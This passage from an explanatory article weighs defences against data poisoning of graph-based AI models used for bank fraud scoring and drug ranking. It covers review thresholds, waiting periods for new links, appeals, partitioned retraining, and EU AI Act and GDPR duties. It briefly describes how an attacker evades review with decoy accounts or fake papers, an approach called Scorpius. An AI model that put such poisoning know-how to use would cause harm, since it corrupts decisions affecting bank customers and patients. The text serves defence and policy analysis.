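An attacker can respond by making the wrong prediction look certain. Suppose the bank reviews every account that scores above 0.40 instead of 0.50. The account owner then needs 24 decoys instead of six to avoid review. But if 5,000 honest accounts score between 0.40 and 0.50, checking them at four an hour takes 1,250 hours.

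Drug rankings allow a more focused check, because a successful attack visibly changes them. After each update, maintainers could look for drugs that have newly entered a disease's top ten and read the papers behind them. An attacker using a method like Scorpius couldn't avoid this check without giving up the high ranking they want. Yang and colleagues didn't test the check, and a well-written fake paper might still convince a reviewer. The review would also delay genuine discoveries that enter the top ten.

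Another safeguard is to wait before using new links, but for claims the wait would have to be very long. Journals took a median of 22 months to retract the microRNA papers that Zhu and colleagues studied, so about half of the retractions would come within a 22-month wait. If journals retract only one fake in 80, that wait would stop about one fake in 160 and delay every true discovery by nearly two years.

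A shorter delay makes more sense for payments. If new links couldn't lower an account's suspicion score for 30 days, a launderer would have to prepare decoys a month in advance. New links shouldn't trigger an automatic block during that time either, or anyone could lock a stranger out with one payment, as happened with the money from Tornado Cash. But a bank can't wait 30 days to stop a theft, so in urgent cases it could hold the payment and have a person review it, which does less harm than closing the account.

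Appeals help only people who know that something has gone wrong. A customer notices a frozen account, but a patient never learns that a useful drug dropped from tenth to eleventh in a model's ranking. Nobody appeals against a missed laundering case, so a bank that learned only from appeals would correct false positives but not false negatives.

An appeal also needs a reviewer who looks beyond the network, because the payments are usually accurate. Zopa filed a fraud marker against the young ticket seller without hearing his account of the sale, the kind of evidence that the payment data couldn't provide. But explaining a decision can teach a launderer which payments to avoid. A bank can reduce that risk by asking the customer about particular payments without revealing the score or the threshold.

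After a successful appeal, the bank should correct the error everywhere it has spread by removing the fraud marker from shared databases, changing the label in its training data and retraining the model. Splitting the data into groups, as PGNNCert does, reduces the retraining. Each link affects only one of the 50 models, so the bank only has to retrain that model after removing a false link.

### What EU law requires

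The EU's AI Act will make protection against poisoning a legal duty for some of these systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their results. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and evasion (inputs designed to cause mistakes). The article doesn't prescribe a particular defence or a minimum k.

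These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank's credit model will therefore have to meet Article 15, while its fraud model generally won't. Software that suggests diagnoses to doctors would probably count as high-risk if a company sold it as a medical device. A drug-ranking model built and used only for scientific research is outside the Act.

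The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, may be more useful to a customer whom a fraud model has wrongly flagged. It generally lets people contest a significant decision that software made alone and ask for a person to review it. But a bank can answer that a person always has the final say, as one did when AlgorithmWatch's reporters asked about its account closures.
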